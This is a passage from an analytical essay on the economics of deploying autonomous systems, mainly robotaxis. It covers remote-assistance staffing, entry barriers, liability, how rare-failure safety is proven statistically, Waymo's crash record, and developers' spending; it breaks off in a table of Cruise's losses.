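Each further nine of reliability saves a tenth as much as the last. A small firm whose system hands over 1% of its tasks has little reason to pay for another nine, and a rival that has done so can undercut it by only about two cents a task. This applies only to cases that the system recognises as difficult. If it fails without calling for help, the firm pays for the damage instead of for five minutes of help.

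Casado and Wang expect such a firm to get stuck relying on people, with a wage bill that grows with every customer. But Waymo told Senator Markey, in a letter that accompanies Interiano's, that requests for help per mile had fallen materially, so its staff did not have to grow in step with its mileage. Outsiders cannot check this without figures the companies refuse to release, though the staffing numbers Waymo published in February 2026 suggest a low cost. With 70 assistants on duty around the clock and 400,000 rides a week, each ride used about 1.8 minutes of their time, including idle time, which comes to 88 cents at an assumed $30 an hour.

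Remote assistants are only part of the robotaxi workforce. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises research by Kaplan and colleagues, who modelled robotaxi costs using observations, documents and interviews with 27 experts. They estimated that robotaxis would need 57% to 76% fewer frontline workers than ordinary taxis, but would still need people to clean, repair and recover the cars. Competitiveness depended most on how heavily a firm used its vehicles and how far they drove each year. Idle cars may therefore harm a small firm's competitiveness more than rare cases do.

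Sharing staff can save money even when people do all the driving. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated Dutch lorries driven entirely by remote control. The fleet never needed more than 0.6 operators per lorry to avoid delays, a labour saving of at least 40%.

Large firms have an advantage in staffing, though. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses the Erlang C formula, with which call centres estimate the chance that a caller has to wait. Applying it to three invented firms, each of which wants no more than 1% of requests to wait, gives these results:

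| Average workload, in staff | Staff needed on duty | Time staff are busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 19 | 53% |
| 100 | 125 | 80% |

The smallest firm pays for four times as much staff time per request as the largest, but it might avoid this by sharing a support centre with other small firms. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) describe startups that offered remote operation as a service, and calculate that a support centre already needed far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car would.

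Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. That estimate now looks too low, because the same assumptions imply that about four people on duty could support Waymo's 3,000 cars, and the company had about 70 on duty. Goodall based the rate on how often automated driving disengaged in Waymo's 2018 test reports. Waymo's cars now request advice even in some situations where they could proceed without it, and its assistants also do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean.

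The Erlang formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, which fails when one event affects many cars. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat unlit traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog that added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order.

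Interiano writes that an Aurora truck will stop safely, for example by pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request for help. That protects the truck, but many cars stopped across a city can still obstruct emergency vehicles. A firm can keep spare staff for days when many cars need help at once, which raises its fallback cost, or it can reduce the need for help. Waymo chose to reduce the need by updating its software so that cars would take a power cut into account and request fewer confirmations, which turned part of its fallback cost back into an engineering cost.

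The law can also stop fallback costs from falling. According to Human Progress, China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles on the road, but has since loosened the rule. At that ratio, 3,000 cars in constant use would need 1,000 operators. If those cars provided as many rides as Waymo's fleet, each ride would use about 25 minutes of staff time instead of 1.8, no matter how rarely the cars needed help.

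## The view that other barriers decide who deploys

On the third view, other barriers limit how many firms can deploy autonomous systems, and making rare cases cheaper to handle would change little. A driverless-car firm that could handle every rare case, and prove it, at no cost would still need cars, riders and a permit. For a firm selling software agents, somebody would still have to train the model the agents run on.

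### Training the models

Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Training a model is a large one-time expense, over $100 million for GPT-4 by an estimate they cite. Answering one more request costs very little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Because the same model can plan a holiday or check code, its builder can also spread the training expense over many industries. Newcomers would struggle to get chips and experienced researchers, and large technology companies held much of the useful data. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition only among models less capable than the best.

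OpenAI's lead did not last. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Over the same period, prices fell by nearly 80% after allowing for quality.

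Training and computing costs still rose. The most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Even as costs rise, more firms can enter if investors cover their losses in the hope of later profits. Korinek and Vipra noted that many observers in 2024 thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which would leave nothing to pay for training. If that continued, some builders would eventually have to leave the market, so the current number of builders does not refute the fixed-cost argument.

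Followers spend much less than leaders. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, while two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over later 12-month periods. OpenAI spent only about 10% of its total on the final training of models it released. A follower that learned from OpenAI's experiments could skip many of its own and spend a larger share on final training. MiniMax spent 23% on final training, but Z.ai spent only 12%, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

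A deployer that licenses a model doesn't have to pay to train it. Adapting the model costs far less, partly because a business often already has the records it needs. For now, a deployer would have alternatives if one builder turned it away. According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026.

### Buying the fleet

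Uber plans to spend $10 billion on 120,000 robotaxis, using cash from its existing business, according to TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026). That is about $83,000 a car if the sum covers the whole fleet, and a startup has no existing business to pay for it.

But a firm can start with 50 cars, which cost about $4 million at that price, and buy more as its business grows. If it leaves the market, it can sell some of the cars, so it would recover more of its money than if it had spent it on engineering. Lenders can also take the cars as security. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expects "plenty of financing" once firms have shown what a car earns in a day, according to The Star's *Uber in talks with banks, private equity firms to fund robotaxi expansion* (2025).

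A small firm may have to pay more to borrow. Even Waymo, which plans to expand from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), reportedly pays 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate on its first loan (Dina, 2026, *'Complement our equity financing with debt'*). On an $80,000 car, that premium comes to $4,200 a year, or about 60 cents a ride if the car is as busy as Waymo's were in February. A rival paying twice the premium would spend about 60 cents more per ride than Waymo, which would hurt the rival but probably not keep it out of the market.

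Some developers no longer need to buy cars. In Uber's earlier deals, the self-driving companies owned and operated the vehicles, but Uber has started buying its own, Fortune (2026) reports. According to S&P Global (2026), Uber has ordered at least 20,000 vehicles from the carmaker Lucid with technology from the self-driving developer Nuro, and has set aside over $100 million for charging hubs. A small developer could enter the market this way if Uber chose its system.

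### Reaching customers

A small taxi fleet also makes its riders wait longer. If idle cars are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√d) miles, where d is the number of idle cars per square mile. That is half a mile with one idle car per square mile and a quarter of a mile with four. Riders who tire of waiting use another service, which leaves the small firm's cars idle for longer.

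A booking platform can solve this problem by offering several fleets in one app. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recently joined more than 30 other autonomous partners on Uber (Singh, 2026, *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*). But Uber controls booking, dispatch and payment, so it could raise its commission or send riders to its own cars first. A developer that relied on Uber for riders would have little power to resist.

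In medicine, patients often do not pay directly for the services they receive. A program that read scans without a doctor might be cheap and reliable but still have no buyers, if insurers paid only for readings by doctors. That would keep out both rich and poor firms, although a rich firm could afford to wait longer for insurers to change this policy.

### When customers rarely switch

Customer inertia, the tendency to stay with a familiar supplier, can also protect established firms. *Customer Capital and Dynamic Barriers to Entry* (Dessein, Li and Sun, 2026) models a market in which new customers divide equally among the existing firms and then leave at a steady rate. Each firm pays a fixed annual cost, so a new firm, which starts with no customers, loses money until it has enough of them to cover that cost.

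Let A be the number of new customers a year, α (alpha) the share of existing customers who leave each year, ρ (rho) the annual discount rate, and c the fixed cost, measured as the number of customers whose payments would cover it. The number of firms stops growing at

A / ((ρ + α)c)

In an invented market, 300,000 new customers arrive each year, and each brings in $100 a year. A fifth of customers leave each year, the discount rate is 10%, and each firm has fixed costs of $10 million a year, which 100,000 customers would cover. The formula gives ten firms. Each eventually has 150,000 customers and makes a profit of $5 million a year.

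An eleventh firm would still stay out. It would win about 27,300 customers a year, each worth $333 over time after allowing for departures and discounting. Together they would be worth $9.1 million, less than its fixed cost of $10 million a year.

This barrier requires both a fixed cost and customers who are slow to switch. Without the fixed cost, a newcomer could stay small without losing money, and if customers switched readily, it could grow quickly. Inertia is probably weak for taxi passengers, who can keep two apps on a phone, and stronger for a business that has connected a refund agent to its payment system.

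Dessein and colleagues also let firms pay for a better product that customers are less likely to leave. Suppose an improvement costs $80 million and halves the share of customers who leave each year, from 20% to 10%. Making the improvement a year earlier costs $8 million in interest and keeps an extra 10% of the firm's customers, each now worth $500. The firm therefore needs 160,000 customers before the improvement is worthwhile. The last firm to enter never has more than 150,000, so it never improves its product. An early entrant can pass 160,000 because it had fewer rivals while it was growing.

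### Permission to deploy

An approval procedure can exclude firms through delay as well as through strict standards. A startup that spends $3 million a month needs $54 million to survive an 18-month review, even if it passes on the first attempt. The cost can also discourage firms from applying, as Sheldon describes for genetically modified crops.

Some laws require human involvement no matter how reliable the system is. If a doctor must sign every report, a firm cannot get permission to deploy its program autonomously by making it more reliable. It has to get the law changed, and large firms can usually spend more on lobbying.

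### Paying for accidents

A firm also needs to be able to pay for the harm its system does. Suppose one robotaxi ride in 10 million ends in a severe crash that costs the operator $20 million. The average cost is $2 a ride for every firm, but the risk depends on size:

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Rides a year | 1 million | 100 million |
| Revenue at $20 a ride | $20 million | $2 billion |
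| Severe crashes expected in a year | 0.1 | 10 |
| Cost of one crash as a share of revenue | 100% | 1% |

The large firm can insure itself by setting aside $2 a ride to pay claims. The small firm will probably have no severe crash in a given year, but one would cost it a year's revenue. It therefore needs an insurer, who has little evidence for setting a price. A million rides without a severe crash rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three in a million. An insurer that assumed that rate would charge $60 a ride. If the large firm had ten severe crashes in 100 million rides, an equally cautious insurer would charge it about $3.40 a ride. Real insurers would also consider test results and the records of similar systems, which should narrow the gap.

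Liability keeps a small firm out only if a law or a business customer requires it to have insurance to pay for crashes. Without that requirement, a company with $5 million in assets can deploy its cars and go bankrupt after the first severe crash. For large firms, the danger is that one software fault could cause dozens of crashes in a week and use up a fund meant to cover ten a year.

These figures illustrate the mechanism, but they don't show how many firms liability excludes in practice. *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025) lists the attribution of liability among the subjects that need more research.

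### Rare-case costs under other names

Supporters of the first view can reply that several of these barriers are rare-case costs. Liability matters because rare failures do harm. If severe crashes became a tenth as common, the average cost in the example would fall from $2 a ride to 20 cents. Regulators require approval largely to establish that failures are rare, so much of what a firm spends on approval is proof cost. Lenders probably charge more partly because an accident or a suspension could stop the cars from earning. Customer inertia protects established firms only when there are fixed costs, which for a robotaxi company could include the support centre and the safety engineers.

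The reply does not address every barrier. Making rare cases cheaper to handle would not lower the price of a car, shorten the wait for one from a small fleet, or remove a legal requirement for a doctor's signature. It might reduce the cost of training a model, but only to the extent that builders train larger models to cope with unusual inputs.

The source of a barrier also affects which remedy would work. If insurers overcharge small firms for having short records, a shared insurance pool could let those firms deploy without further engineering. If the expected claims are too high, a firm needs a safer system or a narrower operating domain.

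### What each view predicts

All three views can explain a market with few deployers, so counting firms will not settle which is right. They differ more clearly in what they predict about costs and reliability:

| | Rare-case costs decide | Costs can be shared or avoided | Other barriers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending before launch | Very high, mainly on engineering and proof | Low for firms that copy, license or start narrow | High only where models, permits or cars require it |
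| Spending after launch | Stays high as firms add nines and enter new places | Modest, with people handling the remaining cases | Grows with the fleet, the customers and the claims |
| Later entrants' costs | Close to the first firm's | Much lower | Engineering may be cheaper, but few firms enter |
| Narrow and broad uses | Many firms in narrow uses, few in broad ones | Many in narrow uses, and more in broad ones over time | Few in either, wherever permission, payment or insurance is hard to get |
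| Richer firms' products | More reliable | Little better than their followers' | No more reliable, unless firms improve them after growing |

A link between wealth and reliability would not be enough to confirm the first view, which holds that a firm must spend heavily on reliability before it has any customers. The same link could arise if firms gain customers first and pay for better quality afterwards, as they do in the model by Dessein and colleagues.

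## How much each extra nine of reliability costs to build and to prove

On the first view, a firm's spending stays high because each extra nine of reliability costs much more than the one before. The increase could come from engineering, from proving that the system is reliable, or from both. A firm might fix a fault in a week and then need years of driving to show that the fix worked.

### Two curves for engineering cost

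In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy claimed that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. He based this "march of nines" on his years at Tesla, where he thinks his team added two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

Let p be the failure rate and k the cost of the first nine. The number of nines is log₁₀(1/p), so if Karpathy is right, the total engineering cost is

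C = k × log₁₀(1/p)

The alternative is that each nine multiplies the total cost by some number, m. With n nines, the cost is then

C = k × m^(n − 1)

This is a power law, because C is proportional to 1/p raised to the fixed power log₁₀ m. The table compares the two formulas for an invented system whose first nine costs $100 million. The figures in brackets show how many firms a $10 billion market could support under the square-root formula, if firms were legally required to reach that many nines and engineering were the only entry cost.

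| Nines | Same cost for each nine | Total triples with each nine | Total rises tenfold with each nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million (10) | $100 million (10) | $100 million (10) |
| 2 | $200 million (7) | $300 million (5) | $1 billion (3) |
| 3 | $300 million (5) | $900 million (3) | $10 billion (1) |
| 4 | $400 million (5) | $2.7 billion (1) | $100 billion (0) |
| 6 | $600 million (4) | $24.3 billion (0) | $10 trillion (0) |

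A regulator could demand six nines and still leave room for four firms if each nine costs the same, but no firm could afford a fourth nine if each one multiplies the total cost by ten.

The evidence for both curves is thin. Karpathy was recalling progress at one company, Tesla, was unsure how many nines it had gained, and measured the work in time. If Tesla's team and computing budget grew over those years, the later nines cost more money even if they took no longer. For the other curve, Casado and Bornstein's rough data figures would make m about 2,100, but data is only part of the engineering cost. Choosing between the curves would require knowing what a firm spent on each successive nine.

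Each extra nine may cost more than the last if a firm finds its faults mainly by driving, because a fault that appears once in 10 million miles takes about ten times as much driving to find as one that appears once in a million. The work for each nine can stay constant only if something offsets this, such as a growing fleet, better simulation, or fixes that each solve many cases. Patel suggested that newer AI models could be one such offset, because they already have the basic perception and common sense that took much of the work on driverless cars. Karpathy was not sure how much of that work the models really save developers.

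A company with a large fleet also finds faults sooner. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, so they encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation about four times a week. Fifty cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week would encounter it about once every 20 weeks.

### The rule of three

The cost of proof is easier to calculate. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and one trial does not affect another. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a firm needs so many clean trials that a system with a failure rate of p would have had only a 5% chance of completing them:

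(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A firm needs about 300 trials without a failure to show 99% reliability, 3,000 to show 99.9%, and 3 million to show 99.9999%.

Each extra nine therefore takes ten times as many trials to prove, however little it cost to build. On Karpathy's curve, going from three nines to four raises the total engineering cost by a third, while the number of trials rises from 3,000 to 30,000. These counts assume no failures. After one failure, the firm needs about 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p.

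*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes use for components, the same formula gives about 64 million miles.

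A system only slightly safer than human drivers is unlikely to drive 275 million miles without a death. If its death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have a 9% chance of doing so. If its rate were 80% below, the chance would be 55%. Spending more on engineering can therefore make safety cheaper to prove, as long as the benchmark stays the same.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for two harder tasks, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

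| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer than people is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion miles are the driving needed to record enough deaths for a precise estimate. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the death rate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths. A fleet that really is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of showing it over 11 billion miles, but only a 50% chance over five billion. A fleet that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for the same 80% chance.

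### What fleet size does to proof

At 1,000 miles per car per week, the time needed to drive 275 million miles depends on the fleet as follows:

| Cars | Miles a week | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 106 years |
| 500 | 500,000 | 10.6 years |
| 4,000 | 4 million | 16 months |

The small firm would change its software many times in 106 years, and evidence about an old version may not apply to a new one. Even Waymo changes its software within 16 months.

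At a hypothetical $2 a mile, any of these fleets would spend $550 million on the driving. A firm that already carries passengers can pay for it out of fares, but one still testing has to raise the money. If a regulator required this proof before the first paid ride, a $10 billion market would have room for only four firms, even if engineering cost nothing and investors were willing to wait.

California requires far less, and Waymo started with far less. It opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo had done a great deal of supervised testing but gathered most of its statistical evidence after launch. So far, companies have not needed proof by mileage to enter the market.

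### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of crash rates for its cars and human drivers. For its own cars, it counts crashes that happen with nobody in the driver's seat, regardless of fault, using reports that a federal order requires it to file. For the human benchmark, it uses police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. It doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better on those measures.

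Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covered more than 220 million miles through March 2026 and reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. On September 24, Waymo extended the record through June. The table adds an earlier analysis by Waymo (2026) for comparison.

| Miles covered | Fewer serious-injury or fatal crashes | Fewer airbag deployments | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
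| Over 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| Over 220 million (to March 2026) | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The June figures also include 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. A 95% reduction in serious crashes puts Waymo about 1.3 nines ahead of human drivers, and an 82% reduction in injuries puts it about 0.75 nines ahead.

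Waymo's cars had three serious-injury crashes over the 271 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 58. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could plausibly lie anywhere between 85% and 99%, so the rise from 92% to 95% is not good evidence that the cars became safer.

The injury figure rests on about 180 Waymo crashes, so it is much more precise, and it has stayed at 82%. Waymo's engineers may have spent their effort on harder places, such as airports, and kept the rate steady while the driving became more difficult. Or other drivers may cause many of the remaining crashes. In 88 of them, one vehicle ran into the back of another. Teoh and colleagues studied an earlier period and found that the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle crashes of this kind. Better software may prevent some of these, but reaching the next nine could depend largely on how other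 people drive.

### Atlanta and the problem of small numbers

Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March 2026 without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes on average over the same distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a 30% chance, or e^(−1.2), of having none.

By June, the distance had reached 8.6 million miles, still with no serious crash, when about 1.9 were expected. The chance of having none by luck is 15%. By the rule of three, it falls to 5% once the expected number reaches three, which takes about 13.6 million miles in Atlanta.

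Results for milder crashes were clear much sooner. By March, the cars had 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in Atlanta, and both differences were statistically significant.

### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They took federal reports on all companies' highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and read the descriptions of 977 incidents. They discarded those that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person might have called the police in 22% of the remaining 736.

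Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo's cars had driven few miles, their crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

Estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco differ widely. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's figure gives more weight to dense streets and includes unreported crashes. The two analyses also differ in how they count Waymo's own crashes and which years they cover. Both find that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, with a reduction of 76% in one and 90% in the other.

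Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's rivals. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### What is known about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. In the places they studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, and the chance of having none would be one in three.

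Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it does not report them separately. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category; otherwise, a system that killed people but seldom injured them would look safe.

### Objections to the comparison

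Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that the human benchmark is far too low because it includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a system safe. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are now, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo also cites a study it conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars.

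Another objection is that empty cars have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an unoccupied Waymo, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It also says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. So empty cars probably explain some of the improvement, but not most.

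Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. Waymo replies that it compares them with people driving in the same areas, though it cannot yet adjust for the time of day. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but the results still don't cover other roads. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and California has now barred its driverless cars from freeways. Crash counts also leave out cases where a car enters a closed work zone without hitting anything.

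Waymo also combines results from many software versions. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it checks each new version against its safety case before release. The public record can therefore show that Waymo's cars have been safer on average, but not that the latest update is safe.

A podcast episode, *Waymo is 5.5 times worse than a human driver* (2026), makes a much stronger claim. Its notes link to IIHS figures on driver deaths by car model. If the comparison is about deaths, it must rest on very few, so one more or one fewer would change the result a lot. Waymo's lower crash and injury rates are much better supported, because the company and IIHS researchers both found them using different methods.

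### Milder crashes as a substitute

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone, and called for other methods. The cheapest method is to count milder crashes, which happen often enough to measure, and assume that severe ones follow the same pattern.

A small firm might be able to prove that its cars are safer than human drivers. Fifty cars drive about 2.6 million miles a year. At the average human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, people would have 9.8 injury crashes over that distance, and cars as safe as Waymo's would have 1.7. Four or fewer crashes would show with 95% confidence that the firm's cars were safer than people. If they were as safe as Waymo's, the firm would have a 97% chance of showing this in its first year. With the lower human rate that Teoh and colleagues used, and their count of Waymo's crashes, the chance would be about 50%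 after one year and 82% after two.

The results would be weaker evidence about severe crashes. Checking whether a proxy like this predicts them requires a fleet that has driven enough miles to measure both. Among human drivers in Waymo's data, about one injury crash in 18 is serious or fatal. At that rate, Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. The proxy overestimated Waymo's serious crashes, and it could underestimate another system's. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. An unusual failure like that would hardly change a count of minor collisions.

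### Simulation and scenario tests

A firm can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times in simulation without risk. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

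A firm can check a simulator by replaying drives it has recorded and comparing the simulated outcomes with the real ones. This is easier for ordinary braking and turning than for severe crashes, because few severe crashes have been recorded. The simulator must also predict how other people would have reacted if the car had behaved differently. Since human mistakes caused the Chandler crashes, replaying them is a poor way to find mistakes that only a machine would make.

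The rule of three also applies to simulated miles, which cost much less than real ones, but the failure rate it bounds is then the rate in the simulator. If the simulator lacks 5% of the dangers on real roads, more simulated miles won't show how the car handles them.

Small firms can buy simulation software, and they can build test cases from the crash data that Waymo lets anyone download. It is harder for them to check the simulator, because they have fewer recordings of their own cars. Firms that license a system could leave this check to the company that built it.

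In a scenario test, the tester sets up a fixed situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, and records whether the car stops in time. The tester can also compare the car with a model of a good driver. Waymo uses a simulated driver who is sober and watching the danger, which partly answers the complaint that the human benchmark is too low. A firm with ten cars can take such a test as easily as one with thousands, though either could tune its software to a published list of scenarios.

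To find out whether scenario tests predict safety, researchers would have to check whether the companies with the best scores also have the lowest crash rates. So far, only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

Small firms could also pool their miles. Researchers already combine data from several carmakers to judge features such as automatic emergency braking. If ten firms each ran 50 cars on the same licensed system, together they could reach 275 million miles in 10.6 years, instead of the 106 years one firm would need alone. The combined record would be evidence only about the shared software.

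## What the first driverless-car developers spent, and which of them quit

On the first view, a firm that builds a driverless system from scratch spends heavily both before and after launch. Six well-funded American developers provide a test: Waymo, Cruise, Argo AI, Uber's self-driving unit, Apple and Zoox. Four quit between 2020 and 2024. The other two, Waymo and Zoox, still carry passengers. Waymo is owned by Alphabet and Zoox by Amazon, both among the world's richest companies.

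The firms disclosed different things, so the table mixes money raised, money pledged and money spent.

| Developer | Years of work | Known money | Furthest point reached without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Alphabet) | 2009 to now | About $27 billion of equity since 2020, and a $5 billion loan | Paid rides in many cities |
| Cruise (General Motors) | 2013 to 2024 | Over $10 billion spent | Paid rides in San Francisco |
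| Apple | 2014 to 2024 | Over $10 billion spent, according to the New York Times | None |
| Argo AI (Ford and Volkswagen) | 2016 to 2022 | $3.6 billion pledged | Trial rides for employees |
| Uber's unit | 2015 to 2020 | $1.07 billion of research spending in 2016–2018 | None |
| Zoox (Amazon) | 2014 to now | About $1 billion raised before Amazon bought it | Paid rides in Las Vegas |

### Waymo

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and renamed it Waymo in 2016. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, found in court filings that Google had spent $1.1 billion on the project by the end of 2015. Nearly all of that must have gone to engineering and testing, because the project had no paying passengers. Waymo took another five years to open driverless rides to the public in Phoenix.

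Between 2020 and 2024, Waymo raised about $11 billion from Alphabet and outside investors. In February 2026 it raised another $16 billion, which valued the company at $126 billion. *RoboTaxi Reboot* (Moavenzadeh, 2026) compares that valuation with the market values of General Motors ($80 billion) and Ford ($55 billion). Waymo took out its first loan in October. It sought more than $3 billion and borrowed $5 billion, Dina reports.

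Waymo plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). It also wants to provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Electrek (2026). These targets are consistent, because 8,000 cars as busy as Waymo's were in February would provide about 1.07 million rides a week. In late October, the company added nearly 250 square miles of service within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's freeway ban followed two weeks later and may slow the plan there.

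The new cars account for only a small part of the $21 billion Waymo raised in 2026. If each of the extra 16,000 cars cost $83,000, the average implied by Uber's robotaxi budget, Waymo would pay $1.3 billion for them, or 6% of the total. At twice that price, they would take 13%.

Alphabet does not publish Waymo's accounts. It reports Waymo with several other young businesses in a division called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). A year earlier the division lost $1.43 billion, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026). Its revenue rose by only 8% over that year. Waymo's own revenue almost certainly grew much faster. Its paid trips in California alone rose from 122,000 a week at the end of 2024 to 315,000 in June 2026,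 according to an industry newsletter, Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026).

Waymo's loss can be no larger than the division's unless the division's other businesses make a profit. If 4,000 cars were each as busy as Waymo's cars were in February, they would provide about 6.9 million rides a quarter, and the loss would be at most $296 a ride. If Waymo expanded to 20,000 equally busy cars, with the same overheads and each new ride just covering its own cost, that maximum would fall to $59. Waymo therefore has a strong reason to expand quickly, but to make a profit it would also have to cut its overheads or earn a margin on each ride.

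### Cruise

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and reported the unit's losses separately, so Cruise's finances are much clearer than Waymo's. The figures below come from General Motors' annual reports and leave out some one-off charges.

| Year | Cruise's operating loss |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.7 billion |
| 2019 | $1.0 billion |
| 2020 | $0.9 billion |
| 2021 | $1.2 billion |
| 2022 | $1.9 billion |
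| 2023 | $2.7 billion |

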